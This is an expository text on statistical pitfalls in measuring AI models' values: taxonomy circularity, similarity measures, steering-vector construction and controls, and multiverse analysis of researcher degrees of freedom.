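The scores above 0.8 are weak evidence that some dimensions predict others, because the original grouping includes the dimensions being tested. A grouping based on five of the six dimensions shares most of its input with the original. If all six dimensions were unrelated, the average of five would still correlate at √(5/6), or 0.91, with the average of all six, and a single dimension would correlate at 0.41, though neither would predict anything about the dimensions left out. Khan and colleagues compared their scores with random assignments of countries to groups, which don't account for this overlap. Grouping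 the countries on three dimensions and comparing the result with a grouping on the other three would have avoided the problem.

Overlap tends to raise the scores, so the low scores are more convincing. One or two dimensions did little better than chance even when they helped to define the target. A separate weakness is that each model answered for only 13 countries, so some countries may be in the same group because the same model answered for them.

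### Anthropic's hierarchy of values

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in real conversations. From a sample of 700,000 conversations, they kept the 308,210 in which the reply required subjective judgement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the values in each one, which gave 3,307 distinct labels. The researchers used k-means to group labels with similar meanings, had Claude 3.5 Haiku refine the groups, and edited the names and descriptions by hand. This produced 266 categories, which they grouped into 26 and then into five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values.

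The researchers specified five top-level categories and four levels in advance, so the result is not evidence that Claude has five kinds of values. But the grouping is not circular, because it relied on the labels' meanings rather than on which conversations they came from, much as a neuroscientist can define a brain region by anatomy.

To validate the labels, the researchers had six reviewers check Claude's labels for 80 conversations. The reviewers agreed with them 98.8% of the time, but they were judging labels Claude had already assigned, and the researchers did not measure how well the reviewers agreed with one another. The figure also doesn't cover how the values were grouped.

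Chance agreement is high at the top level. Practical values make up 31.4% of the values expressed, and each of the other four categories makes up between 11.1% and 22.2%. Two values drawn at random would fall in the same category about 23% of the time. Conversations contained four values on average, and two unrelated conversations with four independently drawn values each would share at least one top-level category about 96% of the time.

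Fine-grained labels can cause the opposite error. Huang and colleagues list "patient autonomy" in healthcare and "learner autonomy" in education as separate values. If a model respected people's autonomy equally in hospitals and schools, its responses would get different labels in the two settings, and it would look inconsistent. Merging both labels into "autonomy" would show that the model is consistent.

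Huang and colleagues used the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a value's frequency divided by its average) to measure how stable each value was across tasks. The most stable were transparency (1.23), helpfulness (1.30) and thoroughness (1.42). Even for these, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so they were stable only in comparison with other values.

This measure also depends on how finely the researcher divides the labels. Suppose 25 equally common labels each have a coefficient of 2.0 and vary independently between tasks. A single category combining them would have a coefficient of 0.4 and look far more stable than any individual label, because the labels' variations partly cancel.

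### Four axes across models and languages

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reduced the same 3,307 labels to four axes. The researchers first merged the labels by hand into 339 values. They sampled 309,815 conversations, drawn equally from three Claude models and 20 languages, and had Claude mark each value as present or absent. A statistical method then found axes separating values that tend to appear in different conversations. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

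The table shows where the models and languages differed most. The numbers are distances from the average conversation, in standard deviations.

| Axis | Differences between models | Differences between languages |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. Caution | Sonnet 4.6 towards deference (0.14), Opus 4.7 towards caution (0.24) | Most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
| Warmth vs. Rigor | Sonnet 4.6 towards warmth (0.17), Opus 4.6 towards rigor (0.10) | Most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigor in English and Russian |
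| Depth vs. Brevity | Opus 4.7 towards depth (0.23), Sonnet 4.6 towards brevity (0.14) | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
| Candor vs. Execution | Opus 4.7 towards candor, Opus 4.6 towards execution | Candor in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

With about 103,000 conversations per model, sampling error in these averages is about 0.003 standard deviations, so the differences between models are not due to chance, but they are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time.

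Different models may have different values, so the language results are the better test of consistency. Languages differed most on warmth versus rigor and on candor versus execution. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. The company has not determined how much of this variation is desirable, since languages have different conversational norms.

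The four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values that remained after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. If the 339 values occurred independently and varied equally, four axes would capture just over 1%, so the axes reflect real patterns. But Claude could score the same on all four axes in two languages and still differ in much of the other 85%.

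A score near the middle of an axis is also ambiguous. The Decoder reports that depth and brevity could appear together in one conversation, as could candor and execution. A conversation with many values from both ends could get the same score as one with none from either, and the two would look consistent if only their scores were compared.

Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels. Labeling errors that vary by language could create false differences between languages. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translation is a good check because it keeps the content nearly constant while the language changes, but Anthropic couldn't rule out remaining bias.

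As further validation, Anthropic notes that the axes match how people describe the models. Users had commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic had called Sonnet 4.6 warm when it launched. The Decoder objects that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check. The users' comments are better evidence, although whoever picks the comments can favour the ones that fit.

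### Grouping values by the effects of training

Both Anthropic studies began by merging labels with similar meanings. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on one value also changes how it treats other values, and whether a taxonomy can reflect those effects.

The researchers started with 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. They trained separate copies of four open models, each on a single value, using two training methods, and compared results for the 49 values that both methods covered. They then tested each copy on up to 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. If a model acted on fairness 60% of the time before training on honesty and 80% afterwards, the effect of honesty on fairness would be 0.5, because training closed half the gap between 60% and 100%.

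The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one value affected the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activations when they gave answers supporting or opposing each value was a better predictor (0.45).

Liu and colleagues therefore used activations to group the 266 categories from Huang and colleagues. Their taxonomy, ValueMap, has four groups: attunement (supporting people's relationships and emotional growth), rigor, stewardship (the long-term welfare of society) and integrity. They tested it by checking whether values in the same group had similar training effects. A taxonomy's score is how many standard deviations better it does than random groupings with the same group sizes.

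ValueMap scored 2.61, compared with 1.62 for the 16 classes used by Chiu and colleagues and 0.95 for the hierarchy from Huang and colleagues. If the scores of random groupings follow a bell curve, about one in six would do at least as well as that hierarchy, and about one in 200 at least as well as ValueMap. The comparison suits ValueMap's purpose better, since Huang and colleagues built their hierarchy to organise thousands of labels, not to predict training effects.

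This test avoids the basic error of circular clustering because Liu and colleagues built the groups from one model's activations and tested them on the behaviour of other models after training. In an earlier step, they chose a clustering method by scoring groupings of the 66 values in the same activations that had produced them. The winning method averaged 25.5 there, compared with 2.61 in the later test. Clusters should look far better in the data that produced them, but circularity may not explain the whole drop, because the value sets and models also differed.

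The boundaries between groups also depend on the model. Liu and colleagues built a second ValueMap from a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B. The similarities between values in the two models had a correlation of 0.82, but the adjusted Rand index between the two taxonomies was 0.24. The index between the original ValueMap and the hierarchy from Huang and colleagues was 0.10.

Sharp boundaries can create this kind of disagreement when values lie along a continuum. Suppose two models place values on a line, their positions correlate at 0.82, and a researcher splits each line at its median. About 81% of the values fall on the same side for both models, yet the adjusted Rand index is only about 0.37. Small shifts in position can move values near the median into the other group. Comparing only the groups therefore understates how similar the two models are, which the researcher could avoid by comparing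 the positions directly.

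## Building value profiles and activation vectors

To compare positions directly, a researcher represents each model or setting as a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists agree. The numbers can come from a model's answers, as in a value profile, or from its internal activity, as in an activation vector. Either way, two lists can agree closely for reasons that have little to do with stable values.

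### Why cosine similarity starts high

In the hospital and school example, a model that chose by coin flip had a cosine similarity of about 0.97. A short derivation shows why. Suppose every entry in two profiles equals a shared mean m plus a random deviation with standard deviation s, and the deviations in one profile are unrelated to those in the other. With n values, multiplying the profiles entry by entry and adding up the products gives about nm², because the unrelated deviations tend to cancel out. Each profile's squared length is about n(m² + s²), because squared deviations are never negative and can't cancel. Therefore

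expected cosine ≈ m²/(m² + s²).

If two profiles each have mean m = 0.7 and standard deviation s = 0.1, and their deviations from the mean are unrelated, their cosine similarity is about 0.49/0.50 = 0.98, although they share only their average level. Centring the profiles, which means subtracting each profile's own mean from its entries, brings the average score for unrelated deviations to about zero. The cosine of two centred profiles equals their Pearson correlation.

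In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) centred their profiles for this reason. They asked 75 models and 376 people in the United States to rate six qualities of an AI system from 0 to 10.

| Quality | Average rating by models | Average rating by people |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and responsibility | 9.81 | 6.93 |
| Social good | 9.74 | 7.25 |
| Performance | 9.24 | 6.73 |
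| Adaptive capacity | 9.04 | 7.46 |
| Relational integration | 8.83 | 6.88 |
| Agency | 1.79 | 3.55 |

The raw cosine between the two columns is 0.99. Centring removes the shared level of the ratings but lowers the cosine only to 0.98, because both groups rated agency (setting and pursuing goals independently) far below everything else. Without agency, the correlation across the other five qualities is 0.04, so nearly all the agreement in these averages comes from agency. Five pairs of averages can't give a precise correlation, though, and individual models may match people better than the average model does.

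In a separate test, 11 models ranked the same six qualities 20 times each, and every model put agency last every time. Lau and colleagues left agency out when they measured agreement between the models, and got a Kendall's W of 0.72, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). With agency included, W would have been about 0.84, and would have been about 0.48 even if the models had ordered the other five qualities at random.

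A correlation also does not measure how strongly a model prefers one value to another. People rated agency 3.5 points below the average of the other qualities. In the quarter of models that matched people worst overall, the gap was 8.9 points. Yet these models' centred profiles still had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human profile. Lau and colleagues therefore multiplied the correlation by a measure of distance, so a model scored well only if it matched both the pattern and its strength.

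Centring matters even more when a researcher expects two profiles to be opposed. Without it, the cosine can't be negative if every entry is zero or more, as with percentages. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or one of eight other values, and recorded how often the models agreed with statements about politics, ethics and personality. The researchers compared these lists by correlation, which centres each list, and found negative correlations between opposed groups of values, as psychologists do in people. The lists describe roles that the models played on request, so they are not evidence of the models' own priorities.

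### Why averages agree

Averaging over many questions also raises agreement. Suppose a researcher scores many models on honesty, and the correlation across models between their answers to any two dilemmas is r. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the models' average scores on k dilemmas and their average scores on k new ones:

r_k = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

When r = 0.05, two single answers are almost unrelated, but for an average over 400 dilemmas the formula gives r_k = 20/20.95, or 0.95. The last column of the table gives √(r × r_k), which measures how well the same average predicts the answer to one new dilemma.

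| Dilemmas averaged | Correlation with an equally long new test | Correlation with one new answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.22 |

The figure of 0.95 means the average is repeatable. If the researcher wrote another 400 dilemmas of the same kind, the models would come out in nearly the same order. But the average predicts single choices poorly, because it explains less than 5% of the variation in one new answer.

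The same is true of a single model. If it chooses honesty in 55% of dilemmas, the share of honest choices in a test of 400 dilemmas will fall between 50% and 60% about 95% of the time. Someone who always predicts the honest choice will still be wrong in 45% of cases. A company choosing a model for millions of conversations may care mostly about the average, but a patient relying on one answer needs that answer to be predictable.

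The formula also doesn't show what the average measures. If the honest option always comes first, a habit of picking the first option will raise the correlation between dilemmas, and the average will be a reliable measure of that habit.

Comparing models with an average human profile can also make them look unusually human. Lau and colleagues found that 56 of their 75 models matched the average profile better than the median person did, but they warn against concluding that the models are "more human than humans". Averaging removes people's individual quirks, and models tend to give regular answers that resemble the average.

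### How researchers build an activation vector

Some researchers look for values in a language model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word) as the model processes text. An activation vector is a direction in the space of these numbers that researchers take to represent a value or trait.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat with a common method called difference of means. The model has 32 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer.

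1. Collect questions that have one answer showing the trait and one answer showing its opposite. For short-sightedness, one question offers $10 now or $100 after a week.
2. Run each question through the model twice, once with each answer filled in.
3. Record the activations at one layer and one token. Braun used layer 13 and the token containing the answer, such as "A" or "B".
4. For each question, subtract the activations for the opposite answer from those for the answer showing the trait. Then average the differences over all the questions, of which Braun used 250.

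In symbols, the vector is

s = (1/n) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)],

where a is the list of activations, xᵢ is a question, and yᵢ⁺ and yᵢ⁻ are its two answers. A researcher can use the vector to detect the trait, by measuring how far new activations lie along it. She can also use it to steer the model, by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes.

An honesty vector built this way describes how a model represents the difference between honest and dishonest answers. It doesn't measure how much the model prefers honesty, so a model that always lied could have a very clear honesty vector. If vectors built from hospital and school dilemmas are similar, the model may represent honesty in the same way in both settings, but it could still choose honesty in only one.

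### Contrast prompts can capture the wrong thing

An activation vector built from two contrasting sets of examples includes anything that differs consistently between them. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, first asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value "security". The texts with it often contained words such as "digital" and "financial", and 22 of their 25 most frequent words were not among the 25 most frequent in the other texts. A vector built from these examples would partly represent online banking. It might also pass a test on held-out examples from the same source, because they would contain the same words.

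Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the characters acted on the opposite value while the setting and sentence structure stayed as similar as possible. This reduced the number of unshared frequent words from 22 to 8, and most of those left were relevant, such as "safe" and "unpredictability". Vectors built from the rewritten examples also steered the model more successfully.

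The choice of contrasting pairs can also make different values look alike. *VIAS* (2026) built vectors for 21 values from pairs in which one response followed all the values relevant to the situation and the other violated them all. The average cosine between vectors for different values was between 0.91 and 0.94 in three models. *VIAS* attributes these high cosines to a shared signal for following or violating values in general, and notes that they don't show that the values mean the same thing. The same problem arises when two value profiles share a mean. If a researcher used such pairs to build one honesty vector from hospital scenarios and another from school scenarios, a cosine of 0.9 between them would be no higher than is usual for two different values.

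### Choosing a layer, a token and examples

The choice of layer can determine whether a steering vector has any effect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tried to make two small models answer "Paris" to questions whose answer was London. Steering worked at one layer in each model but had no effect at the middle layer, which researchers usually try first. Someone who tested only the middle layer could wrongly conclude that the model had no usable representation of the concept.

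Trying every layer is therefore reasonable, but reporting the best layer's score on the same answers used to choose it is circular. Suppose a vector carries no information about honesty, and a researcher uses it to classify 100 new answers at each of 32 layers. Accuracy will average 50% across the layers, but the best layer will reach about 60% if the layers' errors are independent. If she also tries seven kinds of contrast prompts, the best of the 224 combinations will reach about 64%. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the real inflation would probably be smaller.

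The same problem arises if she calculates the cosine between her hospital and school vectors at every layer and reports the highest. She can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of dilemmas and reporting the cosine on another, or by choosing the layer with a criterion that doesn't favour the result she is testing. Jin and colleagues kept layers where a classifier identified the value in more than 90% of test examples. This selection would bias the classifier's reported accuracy, but they measured success by how the steered model answered separate questions.

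Billa offers a way to choose a layer before steering. He applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer and counted how often the correct answer ranked first. Across 24 concepts and five models, a concept's highest score at any layer predicted how well it could be steered, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. The concepts all had single-token answers, so the method may not work for values, which rarely have one correct word.

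The choice of token also matters, because a model computes different things just before it answers and just after. Discarding examples is riskier. A researcher who drops the pairs whose differences point away from the average, then reports how well the remaining pairs agree, has repeated the error of dropping inconsistent dilemmas. Giving every pair equal weight seems to matter less. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that rescaling the differences to the same length hardly changed the vector's direction.

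### Why separation is weak evidence

Researchers often support a vector by showing that it separates the two kinds of examples, but this is easy to achieve with thousands of dimensions. A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, unless all three lie on a line. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always do the same for up to 4,097 points, even if the labels are random.

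Braun fitted linear discriminant analysis to 1,000 activations and plotted the result for the same 1,000. The two kinds of answers were fully separate in the plot, even for a trait on which steering worked poorly.

A difference of means is less flexible but has the same bias. Suppose 500 activations of each kind were pure noise, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Along the vector built from them, the two groups would be about √(2 × 4,096/500) ≈ 4 standard deviations apart, whereas new noise would show no gap on average. The brain imaging demonstration appeared to find people's judgements in random numbers for a similar reason. The bias is smaller for real activations because they vary mostly along far fewer dimensions. Along Braun's vectors for the least steerable traits, the two kinds of answers overlapped heavily.

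Researchers disagree about whether separation predicts successful steering. Across 36 traits, Braun found that steering worked better when the two groups were further apart relative to their spread. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship across 50 behaviours between the size of the difference in activations and how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour (R² = 0.002). The second study did not divide the difference by the spread, which may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that concepts overlap inside the model, so even well-aligned vectors can affect prompts differently, which limits how well steering can be predicted.

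If a direction detects a trait accurately in new examples, the activations contain information about the trait, but the model may not use that information when it chooses an answer. Steering with such a direction can even have the opposite of the intended effect, according to *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026).

### Repeatable vectors with unreliable effects

Braun also tested how much the training prompts matter. He built vectors for each of the 36 traits from seven kinds of prompts, which varied in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples or a filled-in answer. The average cosine similarity between vectors for the same traits ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which two kinds he compared. Yet the vectors from every kind of prompt moved the model's answers in the intended direction on average, and no kind was clearly best.

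Two nearly perpendicular vectors can affect a model to a similar degree. A low cosine between hospital and school honesty vectors could come from differences between the prompts, so a researcher should rule those out before concluding that the model treats honesty differently in the two settings.

The effect of steering varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on the kind of prompt. For individual traits, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. The traits that were easy to steer were mostly the same across kinds of prompts, but the questions on which steering moved the model in the intended direction were much less consistent.

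The best explanation Braun found was directional agreement, which is how closely the differences from individual questions line up with their average. Traits with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversals. This is a correlation in one older model, so it doesn't prove that disagreement causes the failures. But it is consistent with how averaging works, since differences that point in opposite directions cancel out.

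A vector can be repeatable even when the individual differences averaged to build it agree little. For the least steerable traits, a typical difference was more than four times as long as the average of all the differences. If the differences are equally long, a ratio of four implies an average cosine between them of about 1/4², or 0.06. With this cosine in place of the correlation between dilemmas, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that two vectors built from 250 new questions each would have a cosine of 0.94.

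Braun checked repeatability by comparing vectors built from some of the questions with one built from all 500. For most traits, 150 questions were enough for a cosine above 0.95. Those 150 were among the 500, so some agreement was inevitable, but pure noise would have produced a cosine of only √(150/500), or 0.55. The vectors therefore capture something repeatable, but for many traits it doesn't control individual answers.

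### What the angles between values show

Researchers also compare the vectors for different values. Schwartz's theory places human values on a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Jin and colleagues built vectors for his ten basic values in Llama-2-7b-chat and found that vectors for related values pointed in similar directions. But so did the vectors for some opposed values, including security and self-direction. They concluded that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with that of humans.

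A shared signal could also explain this result, because Jin and colleagues compared the vectors without subtracting what they had in common. Suppose a shared signal accounts for 60% of each vector's squared length, and the remaining parts of the vectors for two opposed values have a cosine of −0.5. The full vectors will have a cosine of 0.6 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4, so the values will look compatible. Subtracting the shared signal would reveal the conflict. It is unknown whether subtraction would reveal a conflict between security and self-direction.

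In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 20 values and removed what they had in common by subtracting the average of all 20 from each. They then compared the cosines between the resulting vectors with the angles between values on Schwartz's circle. The best method gave a rank correlation of 0.51 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before training as an assistant, and 0.33 for the assistant version. They had chosen the layer by how well it separated examples for and against each value, which doesn't obviously favour a circle.

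The pattern held with new examples and when every question and answer was paraphrased, so it doesn't depend on particular wording. But the published p-value, below 10⁻¹³, is too small because its calculation assumes that the 190 pairs of values are independent, although they come from only 20 vectors. Randomly reassigning the names of the values and recalculating the correlation would give a fairer test. The circle may also reflect what the models learned about the meanings of the words, since texts about tradition and conformity resemble each other whatever the model prefers.

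Subtracting the average from a set of value vectors can make values appear to conflict when they don't. If a researcher centres only two vectors, they will always point in exactly opposite directions, because their average lies midway between them. With ten unrelated vectors of equal length, the average cosine after centring is −1/9, or about −0.11, and with 20 it is about −0.05. A researcher who has only a hospital vector and a school vector should estimate the shared signal from other values instead.

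### Controls for activation vectors

Each of the usual controls rules out a different explanation.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the average vector | Agreement due to a signal that all the values share | A confusion specific to one value, such as security with banking |
| Shuffling the labels | A result that would appear however the researcher labelled the examples | Anything that always goes with the correct label |
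| Random directions | An effect that any disturbance of the same size would cause | Whether a different but related direction works as well |
| Building and testing in different contexts | Dependence on the wording or topic of the original examples | A misleading signal present in both contexts |
| Steering the model | Information that is present but has no influence | Whether the influence comes from the named value |

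Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested several of these controls in Qwen3-14B. Their vector was meant to make the model stick to the truth instead of agreeing with a mistaken user. They compared it with 320 random directions and 320 shuffled-label vectors, built after randomly swapping the two answers in each pair. They adjusted the strength of every vector to disturb the model's replies to unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

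The real vector shifted the model's preference for the true answer by 4.23 points on the scale of its internal scores. Random directions shifted it by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much, and none shifted it more than the real vector did. Comparing the real vector only with no steering would therefore have overstated how much of the effect was specific to its direction.

One random direction isn't enough for this comparison. Random directions had no clear effect in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), but in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) a single random direction changed a feature's frequency in stories by up to 7.8 percentage points. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) used several random directions at right angles, which sample more of the space than one does.

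The shuffled vectors came much closer to the real one in effect, and four of the 320 had a larger effect. The real vector therefore missed the threshold Luo and colleagues set in advance. They found afterwards that a quarter of the shuffled vectors had cosines above 0.5 with the real one, and all four with larger effects had cosines above 0.80. The differences between paired answers lay largely along one line, so random swaps often produced a vector along that line, and adjusting its strength restored its effect. Researchers who use this control should report how closely the shuffled vectors resemble the real one, because a larger effect from a near copy is weak evidence against the real vector.

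Random directions can also set too low a standard for comparing vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.016, so a cosine of 0.3 between hospital and school vectors looks very large. But Luo and colleagues also drew random directions from the eight dimensions along which activations varied most. The cosines between these directions and the real vector had a standard deviation of 0.34, which makes 0.3 unremarkable.

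Testing in new contexts revealed another problem. Luo and colleagues applied their vectors for two models to 64 new facts, once with a user who was wrong about the fact and once with a user who was right. When the user was wrong, the vectors made both models favour the truth more, on both of the scores used. But in three of the four combinations of model and score, they also made the model favour the truth less when the user was right. There, the vectors seem to have made the models contradict the user, whatever the truth. The researchers would have missed this if they had tested only mistaken users. A vector for honesty could have the same flaw if every honest answer in its examples is unwelcome.

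Steering is the most direct test of whether a direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't show that the direction represents the named value. Abootorabi and colleagues found that vectors trained to produce the desired answers worked about as well on the target value as difference-of-means vectors. But the angles between the trained vectors showed almost no relationship to Schwartz's circle, and steering with them had less predictable effects on other values. A stronger test is therefore to steer one value and check whether related values rise and opposed ones fall.

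Another way to test a vector's label is to check the vector's effect on an unrelated task. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), steering with a vector for power increased power-seeking and ethical violations on a separate benchmark, and steering with one for benevolence reduced both. This supports the labels "power" and "benevolence" better than accuracy on the original questions would. However, it only shows what the model does when someone changes its activations. Testing whether the model gives power or benevolence the same priority in every setting requires examining its choices without steering.

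## Many defensible analyses, one reported result

A researcher makes dozens of choices when she elicits a model's answers, codes them, groups the labels and builds a profile, and her colleagues could defend different ones. If she publishes the result of a single pipeline, readers can't tell whether other defensible choices would have led to the same result.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists call these open choices researcher degrees of freedom. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn popularized the term in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, so a test at the 0.05 level should have given a false positive 5% of the time. They let an imaginary researcher try a few alternatives and report whichever gave a significant result.

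| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten participants per group if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment with 20 students and reported that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.04). They got this result by leaving out a third song and several other measures, and by adjusting for the age of each student's father.

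The researcher in these simulations tries several analyses, but Gelman and Loken's "forking paths" problem can arise even if she runs only one, because her choice of analysis can depend on the data. Suppose a model treats honesty the same way in hospitals and schools. Half of the dilemmas concern staff, and half concern patients or pupils. The researcher plots her data, sees a gap between the settings in the staff dilemmas, thinks of a good reason for it, and tests only those dilemmas. She would have tested the other half if the gap had appeared there. Her chance of a false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost double the nominal 5%.

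### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Giving the same data to many researchers can reveal analyses that a single paper leaves out. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team tested nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions and answered yes or no to each. No two teams analysed the scans in the same way.

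For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result, and for three others, only 5.7% did. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%. If only one team had published, readers could not have known which of its nine answers most other teams would have contradicted.

The teams' intermediate results agreed more than their final answers did. Some teams gave opposite answers even though their intermediate maps of brain activity were very similar, and when the organisers pooled the maps, they found clear agreement on which regions were active. Much of the disagreement therefore arose when teams turned a graded map into a yes or a no. Researchers take the same step when they compare two value profiles and call a model stable or unstable.

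The problem also arises with data other than brain scans. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 29 teams used the same records to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

### How much the best result gains

A short calculation shows how far a researcher can raise a consistency score by picking the best pipeline. Five choices with two options each give her 2⁵ = 32 pipelines. Suppose their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, and are independent of one another. The highest of 32 such scores is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so she can expect a best score of about

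0.70 + 2.07 × 0.08 = 0.87.

The lowest would be about 0.53. From the same answers, one paper could call the model's values stable and another could call them unstable.

The scores are unlikely to be independent, because all 32 pipelines use the same answers. If the model happened to answer more consistently than usual, most of the scores will be higher than usual. The researcher gains nothing from this shared variation, because it is the same whichever pipeline she chooses. If the scores from every pair of pipelines have a correlation of r, the part of the score that differs between pipelines has a standard deviation of only 0.08 × √(1 − r).

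| Correlation between pipelines | Expected best of 32 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 |

This correction applies if 0.08 is how much one pipeline's score would vary between fresh sets of answers. If 0.08 is instead the spread the researcher measured among her 32 scores on one set of answers, the correlation has already narrowed that spread, and she shouldn't correct for the correlation again.

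Extra pipelines raise the best score slowly. With 1,000 independent pipelines instead of 32, it would average about 0.96.

Collecting new answers exposes only some of this gain. If a pipeline scored highest by luck, its score will fall on new data. But some pipelines give high scores to almost any model. For example, a model that answers by coin flip would again get a raw cosine similarity of about 0.97 on new dilemmas. New data can't correct for the choice of such a pipeline, so the researcher has to show what other pipelines would have given.

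### Running every defensible pipeline

The set of all defensible pipelines is called a multiverse, and a specification curve displays their results. A researcher can build one in four steps.

1. List each choice and the options she could defend to a sceptical colleague.
2. Combine the options into complete pipelines, or specifications, and remove combinations that make no sense. She can't both discard neutral answers and count them as half a win, for example.
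3. Run every specification on the real answers and on a null model.
4. Plot the results from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that marks the options behind each one.

A flat curve means that the choices on the list hardly affect the result. If the curve is steep, the grid shows which choices change the result. For instance, if all the high scores come from raw cosines, the claim of stability depends on that measure. Scores on different scales can't share one axis without adjustment, so the researcher should compare each with the null model's score on the same scale.

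If 60 of 64 specifications favour stable values, that is much weaker evidence than 60 separate studies would be, because all 64 specifications analyse the same dataset. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who developed the specification curve, recommend testing the curve as a whole. The researcher shuffles the data to remove the effect, runs all 64 specifications again, and repeats this many times. She then counts how often the shuffled data produce a median estimate at least as high as the real one.

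The main objection to multiverse analysis is that researchers still choose which specifications to include. Suppose a model passes a test under a lenient scoring rule and fails under a strict one, regardless of the other analysis choices. If the researcher includes both rules, half of the specifications pass. If she includes three minor variants of the lenient rule alongside the strict one, 75% pass. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) notes that no multiverse is the correct one, and that including many poorly justified options can hide a real effect.

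Lists of analysis choices can also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that a fixed list missed about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from AI analysts' work, and that one of the missing decisions changed a conclusion. These are good reasons to distrust a statement like "75% of specifications agree", but weaker reasons to go back to reporting one result, because a critic who has the list can add or remove options and rerun the specification curve.

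### When the choices change the answer

The three protocols in *Mind the Gap* showed that a single choice can transform a result. Other researchers have varied several choices at once, mostly in studies that use language models to simulate people. Those studies don't measure a model's own values, but they involve many of the same choices about models, settings and prompts.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) started with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires. One measured the belief that people get what they deserve, and the other measured gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Nine models simulated the same 85 people. Cummins varied the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the model saw the questions all together, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a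 time, which made 252 configurations.

Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people and between −0.26 and 0.71 among the simulated people, depending on the configuration. The closest match, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1. With the same model, the correlation was −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

Some of this range is noise. With 85 people, a correlation near 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.10. Only 232 configurations gave a usable correlation. If they had all shared a true correlation of 0.21 (the average), their results would still have ranged from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. The actual range was clearly wider, so the choices mattered. The jumps between neighbouring temperatures are less certain, because each result comes from only one simulated sample.

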